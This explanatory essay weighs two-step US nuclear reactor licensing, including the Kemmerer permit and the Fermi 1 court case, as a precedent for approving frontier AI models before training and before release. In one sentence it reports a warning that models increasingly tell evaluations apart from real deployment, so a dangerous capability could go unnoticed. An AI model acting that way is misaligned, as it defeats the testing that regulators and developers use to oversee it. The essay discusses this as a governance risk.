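# Two-step nuclear reactor licensing as a precedent for approving frontier AI in stages

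## What is two-step reactor licensing, and why compare it with AI approval?

Under two-step licensing, the United States government approves a nuclear power plant once before a company builds it and again before the company runs it. Congress laid the basis for this procedure in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Some people who work on artificial intelligence policy now want governments to approve frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, in a similar way, once before a developer trains a model and again before the developer offers it to the public. In both fields, officials have to judge something that does not exist yet, and by the time they can inspect it, someone has already paid for it.

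### The reactor and its licenses

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, usually of uranium. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms, and operators hold this chain reaction at a steady rate. In a power plant, the heat makes steam that drives a generator. The splitting also leaves intensely radioactive fragments in the fuel, which keep giving off heat after the reaction stops. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel can melt, and if the surrounding barriers also fail, radioactive material can reach people nearby. A new plant contains none of these fragments until its operators start the first chain reaction.

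The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency led by five commissioners, licenses commercial reactors in the US. It took over this role from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975. The rules for the two-step process are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50).

The first approval, the construction permit, allows a company to build the reactor but not run it. The company submits a preliminary account of the design and its hazards, the NRC's staff and an independent advisory committee review it, and a licensing board holds a public hearing, which the law requires. The second approval, the operating license, allows the company to load fuel into the finished plant and run it. The company submits a final account of the design, along with its operating and emergency procedures. The staff and committee review the plant again, but a hearing takes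 place only if someone with an interest in the outcome requests one and the request is granted. According to the NRC's July 2020 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, all the plants then operating had gone through these two steps.

In 1989 the NRC added an alternative under 10 CFR Part 52, the combined license. This single license allows a company to build a reactor and then run it if the finished plant passes the tests listed in the license. The application must contain essentially the information that Part 50 requires only at the operating license stage, so most of the safety argument happens before construction starts. Afterwards the NRC checks that the company has carried out the listed inspections and tests and that the plant has met the criteria. An opponent who wants a hearing at that point has to show that the company has missed a criterion or will miss one.

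### The dilemma of control

The best-known way of thinking about why one decision might be split in two comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know the harms are coming and be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to say what they should change. Once they know the effects, "control has become costly and slow." Collingridge called this the dilemma of control.

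His example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the problems of lead in gasoline. Today the damage is obvious, but cars are hard to change. The difficulty is partly technical, because other technologies come to depend on the first one and have to be changed along with it. It is also political, and the legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, stresses the groups that grow up around a technology and have an interest in keeping it as it is.

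Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve this dilemma. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little cost, which he called "corrigible" decisions. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct itself costs money, and that early in a technology's development nobody can tell how much to spend on it. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, no one could work out the price of monitoring for it either. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and prediction improves gradually.

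Croy's middle ground is where two-step licensing makes sense. At the construction permit the plant is a set of drawings, and an engineer who has to move a pipe moves a line on paper. A company may get permission to start some groundwork early, but none that bears on nuclear safety, and it has to restore the site if the NRC then rejects the permit. At the operating license the regulator can read a complete design and look at a real building. So the first approval comes when change is cheap and the second when knowledge is good. Neither has both advantages. The hope is that a mistake which slips past the first review, because nobody knew enough, will come to light at the second while the plant is still cold. (Congress did not have the dilemma in mind, of course. The statute is 26 years older than the book.)

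Collingridge himself did most to expose a weak point in this. His 1983 book on nuclear power, *Technology in the Policy Process*, used the British, American and French programs to test theories of how governments make policy. One theory, from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, held that governments do best by taking small steps, with many interested groups pressing their own cases and adjusting to one another. Collingridge liked the theory but found that it did not work for nuclear power, which does not come in small steps. Each plant is large, has a high capital cost and a long lead time, and depends on special infrastructure such as uranium enrichment works. Errors in a technology like that surface late and are expensive to correct.

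Genus and Stirling (2018) report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge found the same signs of inflexibility in system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. On nuclear power, he concluded that societies should not develop technologies this inflexible, and that governments should stop research on the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. One can object that governments chose nuclear power knowingly, and partly because big, expensive, centralized plants suited them.

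If Collingridge was right about inflexibility, the second approval comes when it is hardest to refuse. By then the company has spent most of what the plant will cost, and a refusal would waste that money. Two-step licensing therefore reproduces the dilemma of control it appeared to solve, because the regulator knows the most when acting on that knowledge is most expensive.

Collingridge saw nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma, but Parson counts it among the risks that societies have managed well. The US has had one large-scale failure of a commercial reactor, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the projected number of deaths from the radiation it released is zero. Parson grants that knowledge was poor, since severe accidents are rare and have tangled causes, but he argues that good control made up for it. Engineers could layer safety systems, the danger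 was concentrated in a small number of plants with competent operators, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. He adds that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters. His evidence covers nuclear safety practice as a whole, so it can't show how much of the credit belongs to licensing, let alone to two-step licensing.

The same article puts artificial intelligence in a much harder group of technologies, in which one name covers many different capabilities. A rule that applies to everything under that name will catch some harmless things and miss some dangerous ones. Proposals to license frontier models avoid part of this problem because they apply to particular events in developing a particular model rather than to AI in general.

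### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" closely related to Collingridge's. Governments that act too early may impose useless or harmful rules, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. The emphasis differs slightly, since Collingridge worried that late control becomes expensive, whereas the experts worry about what happens during the wait.

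They also describe how a model is built. The model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. After collecting and cleaning data, the developer begins pretraining, which means running text, images and other data through the network and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but little refinement.

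The developer then refines the base model in post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalizes bad ones. Developers can use human preferences to judge the outputs or, in fields like mathematics and programming, automatic checks. They usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Some tests measure usefulness, and others check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking.

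Then people start to use the model, usually beginning with the developer's own staff. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. They expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, above all for AI research, and think some may never be released. They admit that outsiders know very little about how companies use their models internally.

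At release, the step the public sees, a developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model through a website or programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can still withdraw or change a model it hosts itself, but it can't recall or change copies that other people hold. Monitoring and updates follow release, often with more training.

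These stages overlap, and their relative importance has been shifting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs.

### The proposed match

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorted them into four problem areas: the technology's early history, security between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation, which includes reactor licensing. Critics of such comparisons object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that its development is fast and uncertain, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that a comparison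 can help even if the two technologies are not closely alike, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is also useful.

Several papers discuss ideas close to two-step reactor licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) identifies development and deployment as two points at which a government could require a license. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses approval for training, for releasing weights and for access through an interface, and cites the NRC's construction permit and operating license as one model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the activity is acceptably safe, before a frontier training run, and compares this to the safety cases regulators require for nuclear plants.

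Together, these suggest a simple match between training a model and building a reactor, and between releasing the model and operating the reactor. A training permit would then be any official approval that a developer needs before starting or continuing a frontier training run. A release license would be any official approval it needs before offering the trained model to users or publishing it.

| Reactor | Frontier model | What the regulator can examine |
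|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Training permit | A plan, and predictions about the result |
| Operating license | Release license | The finished plant, or the finished model and its test results |
| Combined license | One approval before training, with the tests for release fixed in advance | A detailed plan first, test results later |

Internal deployment has no obvious place in the table. An AI developer that needs approval only for release could use a model internally for a few months before applying, but the owner of a power reactor can't run it privately before asking for the operating license.

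Reactors and frontier AI models also differ on Collingridge's marks of inflexibility. A leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, while a large reactor costs billions. Pretraining takes weeks or months, while building a reactor takes years. A developer that finds a fault in a trained model can often fix it with more training, but the owner of a faulty plant may have to cut into concrete. Until release, then, a frontier model looks much easier to correct than a reactor. If the developer publishes the weights, the model becomes harder to correct than any reactor, because an owner can at least shut a reactor down.

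The comparison is therefore a hypothesis to test, and there are reasons to doubt it. An operating license presupposes a finished object, but developers keep changing their models after release. It also presupposes that tests reveal how the object will behave in use, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Most seriously, the comparison treats training like construction, a period when the product is expensive but harmless. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that a deployment license would be enough on its own, partly because a model can be stolen or leaked before its developer deploys it. If they are right, a training permit has to guard against dangers that, in a reactor, begin only when operators start it up.

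## What must an applicant prove before building a reactor, and what before running it?

A company with a construction permit can pour concrete and install pipes, but it needs separate approval even to receive nuclear fuel. The NRC can therefore accept an incomplete safety argument before construction, as long as the company completes it before operating the reactor.

The most recent large example is Kemmerer Unit 1, a power plant in western Wyoming. TerraPower is building it, and its subsidiary US SFR Owner holds the permit. Every commercial power reactor now running in the US is cooled by ordinary water, but this one sits in a pool of liquid sodium. The sodium stays near atmospheric pressure, so a leak would not throw radioactive material outward with much force. A second sodium loop carries the heat to molten salt, which the plant stores in tanks and uses to make steam. The reactor can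 therefore run at a constant 840 megawatts of heat while the electrical output follows demand, up to 500 megawatts.

### From application to permit

The NRC encourages companies to talk to its staff well before they apply. *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (Lutz and White, 2024) describes two useful forms of this early contact, both of which TerraPower used. A company can submit a "topical report" on one critical technical issue, and the staff's formal finding on it can support the later application. The company can also ask for a readiness assessment, in which the staff read a draft application and point out the gaps.

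The application contains the preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the design, along with an environmental report and financial information. TerraPower applied on March 28, 2024. Its chief executive, Chris Levesque, put the application's length at 14,000 pages in POWER's *A Historic First*.

The staff first check that an application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, they can ask for more information or decline to review it. They accepted TerraPower's application for review on May 21, 2024, and on June 4 published a notice inviting anyone with an interest in the matter to request a contested hearing, but nobody did.

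Two reviews then ran in parallel. In the safety review, the staff compare the preliminary report with the regulations and question the company where it is incomplete. They finished their safety evaluation of Kemmerer in November 2025, nine months ahead of their original schedule. They credit a small core team, extensive audits and shorter write-ups in the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025). They also had agency lawyers concentrate on the parts that seemed riskiest. This is the staff's own account, and they had a reason to advertise their speed, since the same paper presents it as evidence that they were responding to a May 2025 executive order on reforming the agency.

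The environmental review covered wildlife, water, archaeology and the local economy, and compared the project with two other Wyoming sites and with not building at all. In February 2025 the staff concluded that construction would harm two archaeological sites. TerraPower paid for more digging to find out which parts of the sites mattered, then changed its plans for a parking lot that had not yet been built and moved a utility corridor. The staff withdrew the finding, and Wyoming's historic preservation office agreed.

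The independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the application and parts of the staff's evaluation. In a letter dated November 16, 2025, it supported the permit but listed several subjects that would need special attention before operation.

The mandatory hearing, which takes place even when nobody objects, came last. For Kemmerer, the five commissioners held it themselves, in writing. They took the staff's paper as the main testimony and sent nine questions to the staff and the company. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*, they considered whether the record was adequate and whether the staff's findings had reasonable support "in logic and fact", rather than reviewing the application afresh. They made their own judgment on the overall environmental balance. The hearing therefore checked the staff's work largely from the staff's own documents, with no opponent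 to point out omissions.

The commissioners authorized the permit on March 4, 2026, and the staff issued it on March 9.

| Step for Kemmerer Unit 1 | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | March 28 to May 21, 2024 | 8 weeks |
| Staff safety review | May 2024 to November 2025 | 18 months |
| Environmental review | June 2024 to October 2025 | 16 months |
| Advisory committee meetings and letter | October 8 to November 16, 2025 | 6 weeks |
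| Commissioners' hearing | December 23, 2025 to March 4, 2026 | 10 weeks |
| Whole process, application to permit | March 28, 2024 to March 9, 2026 | Just over 23 months |

### The two sets of findings

The NRC must make certain findings before it issues a construction permit or an operating license. Section 50.35(a) of the federal regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, lists the findings for a permit based on an incomplete design. Section 50.57, in eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*, lists those for the operating license. Section 50.35(c) adds a requirement about the final design, and other sections contain the permit findings on the company and on national security.

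| Subject | Before building | Before running |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The applicant has described the proposed design, its main engineering criteria and its major safety features | The final design gives reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public |
| Missing information | It can reasonably wait, and the applicant will supply it in the final safety analysis report | The applicant has submitted the complete final report |
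| Unsolved safety questions | The applicant has described the features that need research and has a program reasonably designed to settle the questions, with reasonable assurance of success by the latest completion date | No equivalent allowance |
| The plant | There is reasonable assurance that the company can build and operate it at that site without undue risk | It is substantially complete, matches the permit and application, and will operate in line with the rules |
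| The company | It has the technical ability and the money to design and build the plant | It has the technical ability to run the plant and, unless it is an electric utility, the money |
| National security | The permit will not harm it | The license will not harm it |

The rules for both approvals use the phrase "reasonable assurance", and neither gives a number for it. The regulator is supposed to be as confident at the first approval as at the second, but about something different. Before construction, it must be confident in a forecast about a plant whose design isn't finished. At Kemmerer, the staff assessed whether the preliminary design gave assurance that the final one would conform to its "design bases", meaning the functions that the safety equipment must perform and the limits it must stay within. Before operation, the regulator judges a particular plant that exists.

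The forecast also covers operation. A company can't get a permit just by showing that construction will be safe. The NRC would have to refuse the permit if it thought the plant could never run at that site without undue risk.

But the permit does not commit the NRC to the design. Under section 50.35(b), the NRC approves the safety of a particular feature only if the applicant asks and the permit includes the approval. The applicant can ask at the start or later, through an amendment. TerraPower did not ask, so the staff made no finding that any individual feature was safe, and the commissioners noted that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design."

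An applicant has a good reason not to ask for final approval of its design before construction, because it can then change the design while building. The NRC's *Pre-application Process* presents this freedom as an advantage of the two-step route. The risk is that the NRC may reject a change at the operating license stage, after the company has built it. TerraPower has taken that risk with a type of reactor that no US company now runs commercially.

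Under the Atomic Energy Act, as given in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), the NRC "shall" issue the operating license for a completed reactor if it finds that the company has built the plant as authorized and will operate it in line with the law, and if nobody shows good cause for refusal. On that wording, the commissioners could not refuse a sound plant merely because they had come to dislike the project. But the construction permit does not guarantee that they will make the required findings.

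The Supreme Court upheld this division between the two approvals in 1961. Part 53, an alternative set of reactor licensing rules that took effect in April 2026, has a similar second step (eCFR, *Issuance of operating licenses*).

### How a safety question can stay open

The most unusual part of section 50.35(a) is that it lets an applicant start building with safety questions unanswered. The applicant has to describe each safety feature that still needs research and commit to a suitable research program. The NRC needs reasonable assurance that the program will settle the questions by the latest construction completion date in the application. For Kemmerer, that date is February 28, 2031.

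TerraPower listed seven research items. They include how well air will carry heat away from the reactor when the normal cooling systems are unavailable, and the grip of the machine that moves fuel inside the reactor vessel. Others concern the structure that holds the core in place, protective coatings, the testing used to check the design, and how metals will hold up over years of heat and radiation.

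The remaining item is probably the most serious. In the heat exchangers between the second sodium loop and the salt, a metal wall separates the hot sodium from the hot salt, which react with each other. Earlier reactors offer little experience with this arrangement, and the staff described the exchanger's design as still conceptual. TerraPower intends either to make a reaction impossible or to show that any credible failure would bring only negligible amounts of sodium and salt together, and it needs more research to do so.

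In response, the NRC's *Construction Permit* requires TerraPower to report every year on its research into the exchangers and their materials, starting by December 31, 2026. TerraPower must also report annually on the wider materials research and, by the same date, submit a full assessment of how the important components could degrade. The annual reports let NRC staff spot problems early and decide what to look at during construction.

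But the staff called these conditions "confirmatory", because they had made the findings for the permit without needing to evaluate the reports. The exchanger has not been finished, so the staff had no test results from it. Their confidence that TerraPower would solve the sodium-salt problem rested on a reasonable plan for solving it and on the knowledge that TerraPower could not get an operating license without a solution.

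Letting TerraPower build before it finishes this research is reasonable because the NRC does not have to accept a bad result. If the research goes badly, TerraPower can redesign the exchanger, and if it finds no acceptable design, the NRC can refuse the operating license. The public faces very little risk in the meantime. The company, its investors and the taxpayers supporting the project bear the financial loss. The weak point is again Collingridge's dilemma, because officials might find it hard to insist on a costly redesign of a plant that is almost finished, even though they have the legal power to do so.

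A construction permit expires if the company misses its latest completion date, but the NRC will extend it for good cause. eCFR's *Conditions of construction permits, early site permits, combined licenses, and manufacturing licenses* lists "developmental problems attributable to the experimental nature of the facility" as good cause, so a company whose research runs late can ask for more time.

### What Kemmerer's permit settled and what it left

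The seven research items are only part of what remains open. Under section 50.35(a)(2), the applicant can also postpone supplying ordinary technical information, which needs engineering work rather than new research. At Kemmerer, the applicant postponed a lot of this information.

TerraPower's application was the first for a US power reactor to rely fully on a method that the nuclear industry developed and the NRC staff endorsed in 2020. Under this method, engineers start with a preliminary design and list the accidents it could have, from common faults to very rare ones. They estimate how often each would occur and how much radiation it would release, then work out how the plant's equipment would respond. The results help them decide which equipment should meet the strictest standards. They change the design where the margins are too thin and run the analysis again.

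This depends on a good list of accidents, and the list was incomplete when the NRC issued the permit. The preliminary risk assessment covered faults that begin inside the plant, at power and while shut down, but left out earthquakes, internal fires, internal flooding and high winds. The staff did consider earthquakes separately, by examining what would happen if several components failed together and estimating the radiation doses with no protective measures. As a result, TerraPower tightened its seismic requirements for some equipment and for pipes containing sodium. Some equipment may still move into a different safety category when the final assessment adds the missing hazards.

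Sodium fires are another example, since sodium can burn in air and reacts with water and concrete. The commissioners asked whether existing fire standards were suitable for a plant like this. Both the staff and TerraPower said they were good enough to support a construction permit. The staff added that the fire protection strategy depends heavily on the final plant design, so TerraPower will have to develop it in coordination with construction. That seems reasonable for a permit, but it means builders may pour concrete before engineers have worked out how to protect it from burning sodium.

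The advisory committee's list for the operating license review is longer. It includes the passive cooling system, the reactor's response to sudden changes in the chain reaction, earthquake design, and the size of the safety margins. It also includes "functional containment", which means relying on a series of barriers, such as the metal around the fuel and the boundary of the sodium pool, to hold in radioactive material. Most existing power reactors have a strong, airtight building for this purpose. If the committee found the barriers inadequate during that review, adding such a building would be extremely awkward.

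The NRC settled several matters. It accepted the site and the environmental review, and found that TerraPower's subsidiary had the technical and financial ability to build the plant. It accepted the principal design criteria, the basic safety requirements for the design, which TerraPower had to write specially because the NRC's general set was made for water-cooled reactors. It also accepted the method for analyzing risk and granted four exemptions from its regulations, including one concerning the more highly enriched fuel and another concerning the analysis of emergency cooling.

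These decisions remain in force to some extent, but the permit fixes what the plant must achieve much more firmly than how it will achieve it. The staff and TerraPower agreed to consider amending the permit if the company made important changes to the design criteria or gave a component a lower safety classification. The company can make most other design changes under its own quality controls, while the staff follow them through inspections and required reports.

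### Building under inspection

A permit holder must run a quality assurance program, a system of checks to make sure everyone builds what the engineers specified. The permit holder needs NRC approval before weakening the program. TerraPower must also appoint quality overseers who are sufficiently independent of cost and schedule concerns. NRC staff wanted this requirement stated explicitly because the same people held key positions in both TerraPower and its subsidiary.

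The company must investigate any departure from requirements that might create a substantial safety hazard, normally within 60 days. If the problem is reportable, the staff who evaluated it have five working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC. A written report follows within 30 days. The company must report a defect even if the repair is simple. These reports matter because an inspector can't easily see whether the steel inside a finished wall was placed correctly.

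When TerraPower digs the foundations for its safety-related structures, it must map the exposed rock, which nobody could have inspected earlier, and tell the NRC when the results are available. NRC staff want to confirm that the bedrock has no fractures or other features that could affect the plant.

TerraPower broke ground at Kemmerer in June 2024, POWER reported, before it had a permit and within weeks of the NRC accepting its application. It could start early because much of the plant is not nuclear. The salt tanks and turbines are on a separate part of the site, and the NRC expects that a failure there would not affect the reactor's safety. In May 2025 the staff granted an exemption covering construction of that section. Levesque says about two-thirds of the plant falls under Wyoming's authority rather than the NRC's. So the investment that makes a later refusal painful began to build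 up before the first approval.

The project has since lost its main contractor, Bechtel, and TerraPower will seek new bids for the engineering, procurement and construction contract, according to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026). TerraPower expected work to continue as planned and still intended to have the plant in service in 2031, according to Bleizeffer's *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (September 21, 2026).

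Bechtel's departure puts pressure on a tight schedule, though it does not cancel the permit, which belongs to TerraPower's subsidiary. The permit's earliest completion date is August 30, 2030, and its latest is six months later. If the second review took as long as the first, TerraPower would have to apply for its operating license by about March 2029 to have an answer by the latest completion date. It would then have ten months to load fuel, test the reactor and enter service in 2031. A shorter review would allow more time, but the second review must cover everything the first one postponed.

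### From a finished plant to full power

The operating license application contains the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant as built, including any changes made during construction. The company can submit parts of the report as they are ready, and the staff can start evaluating them. It must also submit technical specifications, which set the limits within which operators must keep the plant, and plans for fire protection, security and emergencies.

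The staff and the advisory committee then review the plant again, and the staff update the environmental review. If nobody asks for a hearing and the NRC doesn't order one, it bases its decision on the written reviews.

The rules require the plant to be "substantially" complete, so the NRC can issue the operating license with some construction unfinished. It must attach any conditions needed to keep operation safe while the company finishes the work. This allowance covers only unfinished construction, so it does not let the company start operating with an unresolved safety question, as a construction permit lets it start building with one.

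Once a plant has its operating license, operators begin power ascension, in which they load the fuel, start the first chain reaction and raise the power in steps, testing the plant at each one. Under Section 50.57(c), permission to operate can also come in steps if a hearing on the license is still under way. The company can ask to test the reactor at no more than 1 percent of full power, and then to operate it at higher levels short of full power. If opponents contest the request, the officer in charge of the hearing must settle the disputed points that bear on the limited operation before allowing it.

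At Kemmerer, 1 percent of full power would be 8.4 megawatts of heat. A month at that level would split about as many atoms as seven hours at full power, so the fuel would contain far less of the radioactive material that makes an accident dangerous. Operators could check that the pumps, instruments and shutdown systems worked during a real chain reaction while the consequences of a failure were still small.

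Section 50.57(c) lets a company begin testing while a dispute continues, but it doesn't require the NRC to approve every increase in power separately. Where there is no dispute, the company can receive a full license and carry out the tests under the license's conditions. In either case, the NRC makes its findings on the activity it is allowing before the tests begin, and the tests can still reveal faults that neither review found.

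## Why may a reactor be built before it is shown to be safe?

The U.S. Supreme Court answered the legal question in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The case concerned Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor, like the one at Kemmerer, on the Michigan shore of Lake Erie. Three labor unions objected that the AEC had let a company start building it before anyone knew whether it could run safely. The Court ruled against the unions. The company finished the reactor, and some of its fuel melted in 1966.

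### A permit on incomplete information

Walker Cisler, the president of the utility Detroit Edison, led the project. He had brought utilities and equipment makers together in the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), which applied to the AEC in January 1956. The reactor site was about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 from Toledo, and about two million people lived within 30 miles of it.

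PRDC wanted to build a fast breeder reactor. Most reactors use a material such as water to slow the neutrons that split the fuel. A fast breeder does not slow them, and some of them turn a surrounding blanket of uranium into plutonium, which can also fuel a reactor. PRDC's design would make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it used.

The AEC had little experience with breeder reactors. In November 1955 the core of its small experimental breeder in Idaho partly melted during a test that lasted about two seconds. The scientists had known the core could melt, but after a misunderstanding the operator began to shut the reactor down by the slower of two methods. Experts were worried because the reactor had sped up as it got hotter, whereas a stable reactor slows down, and at first nobody could say for certain why it had sped up.

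On June 6, 1956, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which also reviewed Kemmerer, sent the AEC its views on PRDC's plan. The committee knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor was unsafe, but it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that PRDC could run it at that site without endangering the public. It wanted the AEC to do much more research on fast reactors and could not say whether the answers would arrive by the time PRDC hoped to start running the reactor.

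Mazuzan and Walker (1997), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation by two NRC historians, show that the members disagreed about how hopeful to be. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, put his own confidence at about 95 percent and that of some colleagues as low as 50. But even Brooks wrote that a technology this new would probably bring "serious surprises which were not anticipated by the designers", many of them in details that looked trivial. Research on the known problems could not remove this worry, and he thought the best protection was to build and run a prototype first.

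The AEC's staff agreed that information was missing but expected PRDC to supply it before operation. On August 1 the commissioners voted three to one for the permit. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit without first being satisfied about safety. He thought the chances of solving the problems were very good and that waiting might delay an important program. The AEC issued the permit on August 4 without a public hearing, as the law then allowed.

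The AEC had an interest in approving the reactor, because Congress had also given it the job of promoting nuclear power and PRDC's reactor was part of its program for doing so. Five weeks before the vote, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House subcommittee that he intended to be at the groundbreaking on August 8. The AEC also asked Congress to keep the advisers' letter confidential, although a senior AEC official had already given PRDC a copy. In October the AEC released the letter and admitted that the request had been a mistake.

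### The unions' challenge

The unions, among them the United Automobile Workers, asked the AEC on August 31 to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. They had political reasons as well as safety ones. Organized labor wanted the government to take a larger part in developing nuclear power, and a staff member urged his union's president, Walter Reuther, to use the permit against Strauss. Reuther said publicly that the only issue was the reactor's safety. The unions' main evidence was the letter from the AEC's own advisers.

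The AEC granted the hearing but let construction continue. At the hearing in 1957, the physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to PRDC, explained that engineers could look for the kind of instability seen in Idaho by slightly varying the finished reactor's power at a low level and measuring its response. He said this would reveal an instability long before the reactor reached the power at which the instability became dangerous. Manson Benedict, one of the more cautious advisers, accepted that such tests could work, but he wanted scientists to find the cause of the Idaho instability before anyone tried them at Fermi 1.

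In its final decision of May 1959, the AEC kept PRDC's construction permit in force. It conceded that nobody had "positively established" that a reactor like this could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material, but it was satisfied that research would settle the matter before PRDC finished building. The commissioners wrote that they required a lower degree of "reasonable assurance" for the construction permit than they would for the operating license.

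The unions went to court, and in June 1960 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them two to one in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machineworkings v. United States*. Judge Henry Edgerton held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation, and could not substitute predictions about what scientists would learn later. He also held that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to put a reactor near so many people.

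PRDC expected to spend $44 million on the project. Edgerton's practical argument was that if a company spends that much without assurance that its reactor can run safely, the pressure to let it run anyway "will be great and may be irresistible."

Judge Warren Burger, dissenting, thought his colleagues had drawn "out of thin air" the premise that a large investment would sway the regulator. PRDC's sponsors were large companies that could afford to lose $50 million and knew they were taking a scientific gamble. If the reactor failed the safety test, they would own a plant they could not use, and the country would have learned something. He could not believe that commissioners under oath would approve a dangerous reactor to rescue investors. Yet he accepted that in a mature commercial industry, such as broadcasting, a large investment might subtly influence the regulator. His confidence therefore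 depended partly on Fermi 1 being an experiment.

### What Congress heard in 1954

Much of the legal argument was about what Congress had meant in the Atomic Energy Act. Industry witnesses had told the committee handling the bill that a company could spend large sums on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. They called this unfair and said it would discourage private investment. One of them represented the Detroit Edison group that later became PRDC. Congress did not change the provision, and the industry failed to get it amended the next year.

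Senator Hubert Humphrey worried that the AEC would not dare to refuse a license once a company had put substantial capital into a reactor. He told the Senate that there would be "considerable pressure, and justifiably so", to license it. He proposed an amendment to bar the AEC from issuing a construction permit until it had completed the procedures for a license application. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who was managing the bill, assured him that a permit and a license were "equivalent" and that the amendment was unnecessary, so Humphrey withdrew it.

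The appeals court took this exchange to mean that the safety requirements for a license applied to a permit too. It also relied on a statement in a committee report that the AEC would have to license a plant built as its permit specified. If so, the AEC would have to judge safety before issuing the permit, because it would have no later chance.

The Supreme Court's majority replied that the committee's sentence must have been a slip, because the Act plainly sets further conditions for the license. The industry's failed complaint was good evidence for this, since it showed that the companies knew a permit did not guarantee a license. The majority was less convincing on Humphrey. It read his amendment as a request for procedures such as notice and hearings, which fits the wording. But Humphrey argued that money already spent would prejudice the decision, and a hearing before construction would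 do little to prevent this if the AEC could still postpone the safety question.

### The two opinions

The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court on June 12, 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, began with the AEC's regulation, under which the first finding rested on incomplete information and concerned only a reactor "of the general type proposed". It made little sense to demand as much certainty about a general type as about a final design.

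He thought the AEC had a good reason for treating the two differently. Reactor technology was changing quickly, and a design that was up to date at the permit would probably be out of date later. "Problems which seem insuperable now may be solved tomorrow," he wrote, perhaps during construction itself. The AEC had used the same procedure for all nine of its permits for developmental power reactors, and the congressional committee that oversaw it had never proposed a change. (Senator Clinton Anderson, who had led that committee, had told the government's lawyer that its members were holding back only because the case was in court.)

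Brennan then addressed what he saw as the unions' underlying fear, that the AEC would be unable to ignore PRDC's investment when it decided on the operating license. PRDC had known for years that it was building at its own risk and that "all its funds may go for naught." The government and PRDC had both conceded that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment in that decision. The second review was still to come, the unions could contest it and go back to court, and the AEC would allow full power only after a series of smaller steps. The Court would not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers. It also rejected the "compelling reasons" test for sites near cities because it found no such test in the Act or the regulations.

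Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, called the AEC's approach "light-hearted" and answered that the agency had to make the safety finding before construction "or not at all". He wrote that after a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", partly because of the desire to save the investment and partly because "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

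Brennan and Douglas disagreed about the Act, but they addressed largely different questions about the money invested in the plant. Brennan wrote that the law barred the commissioners from considering it, and Douglas wrote that it would affect them anyway. Such a ban is hard to enforce when the standard is as loose as "reasonable assurance". An official who does not want to waste a finished plant can sincerely decide that the evidence for its safety is good enough, and the written decision need not mention cost. A court is also unlikely to catch this. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, wrote privately that judges could not second-guess the AEC on safety, so it could make mistakes "which no one else can correct".

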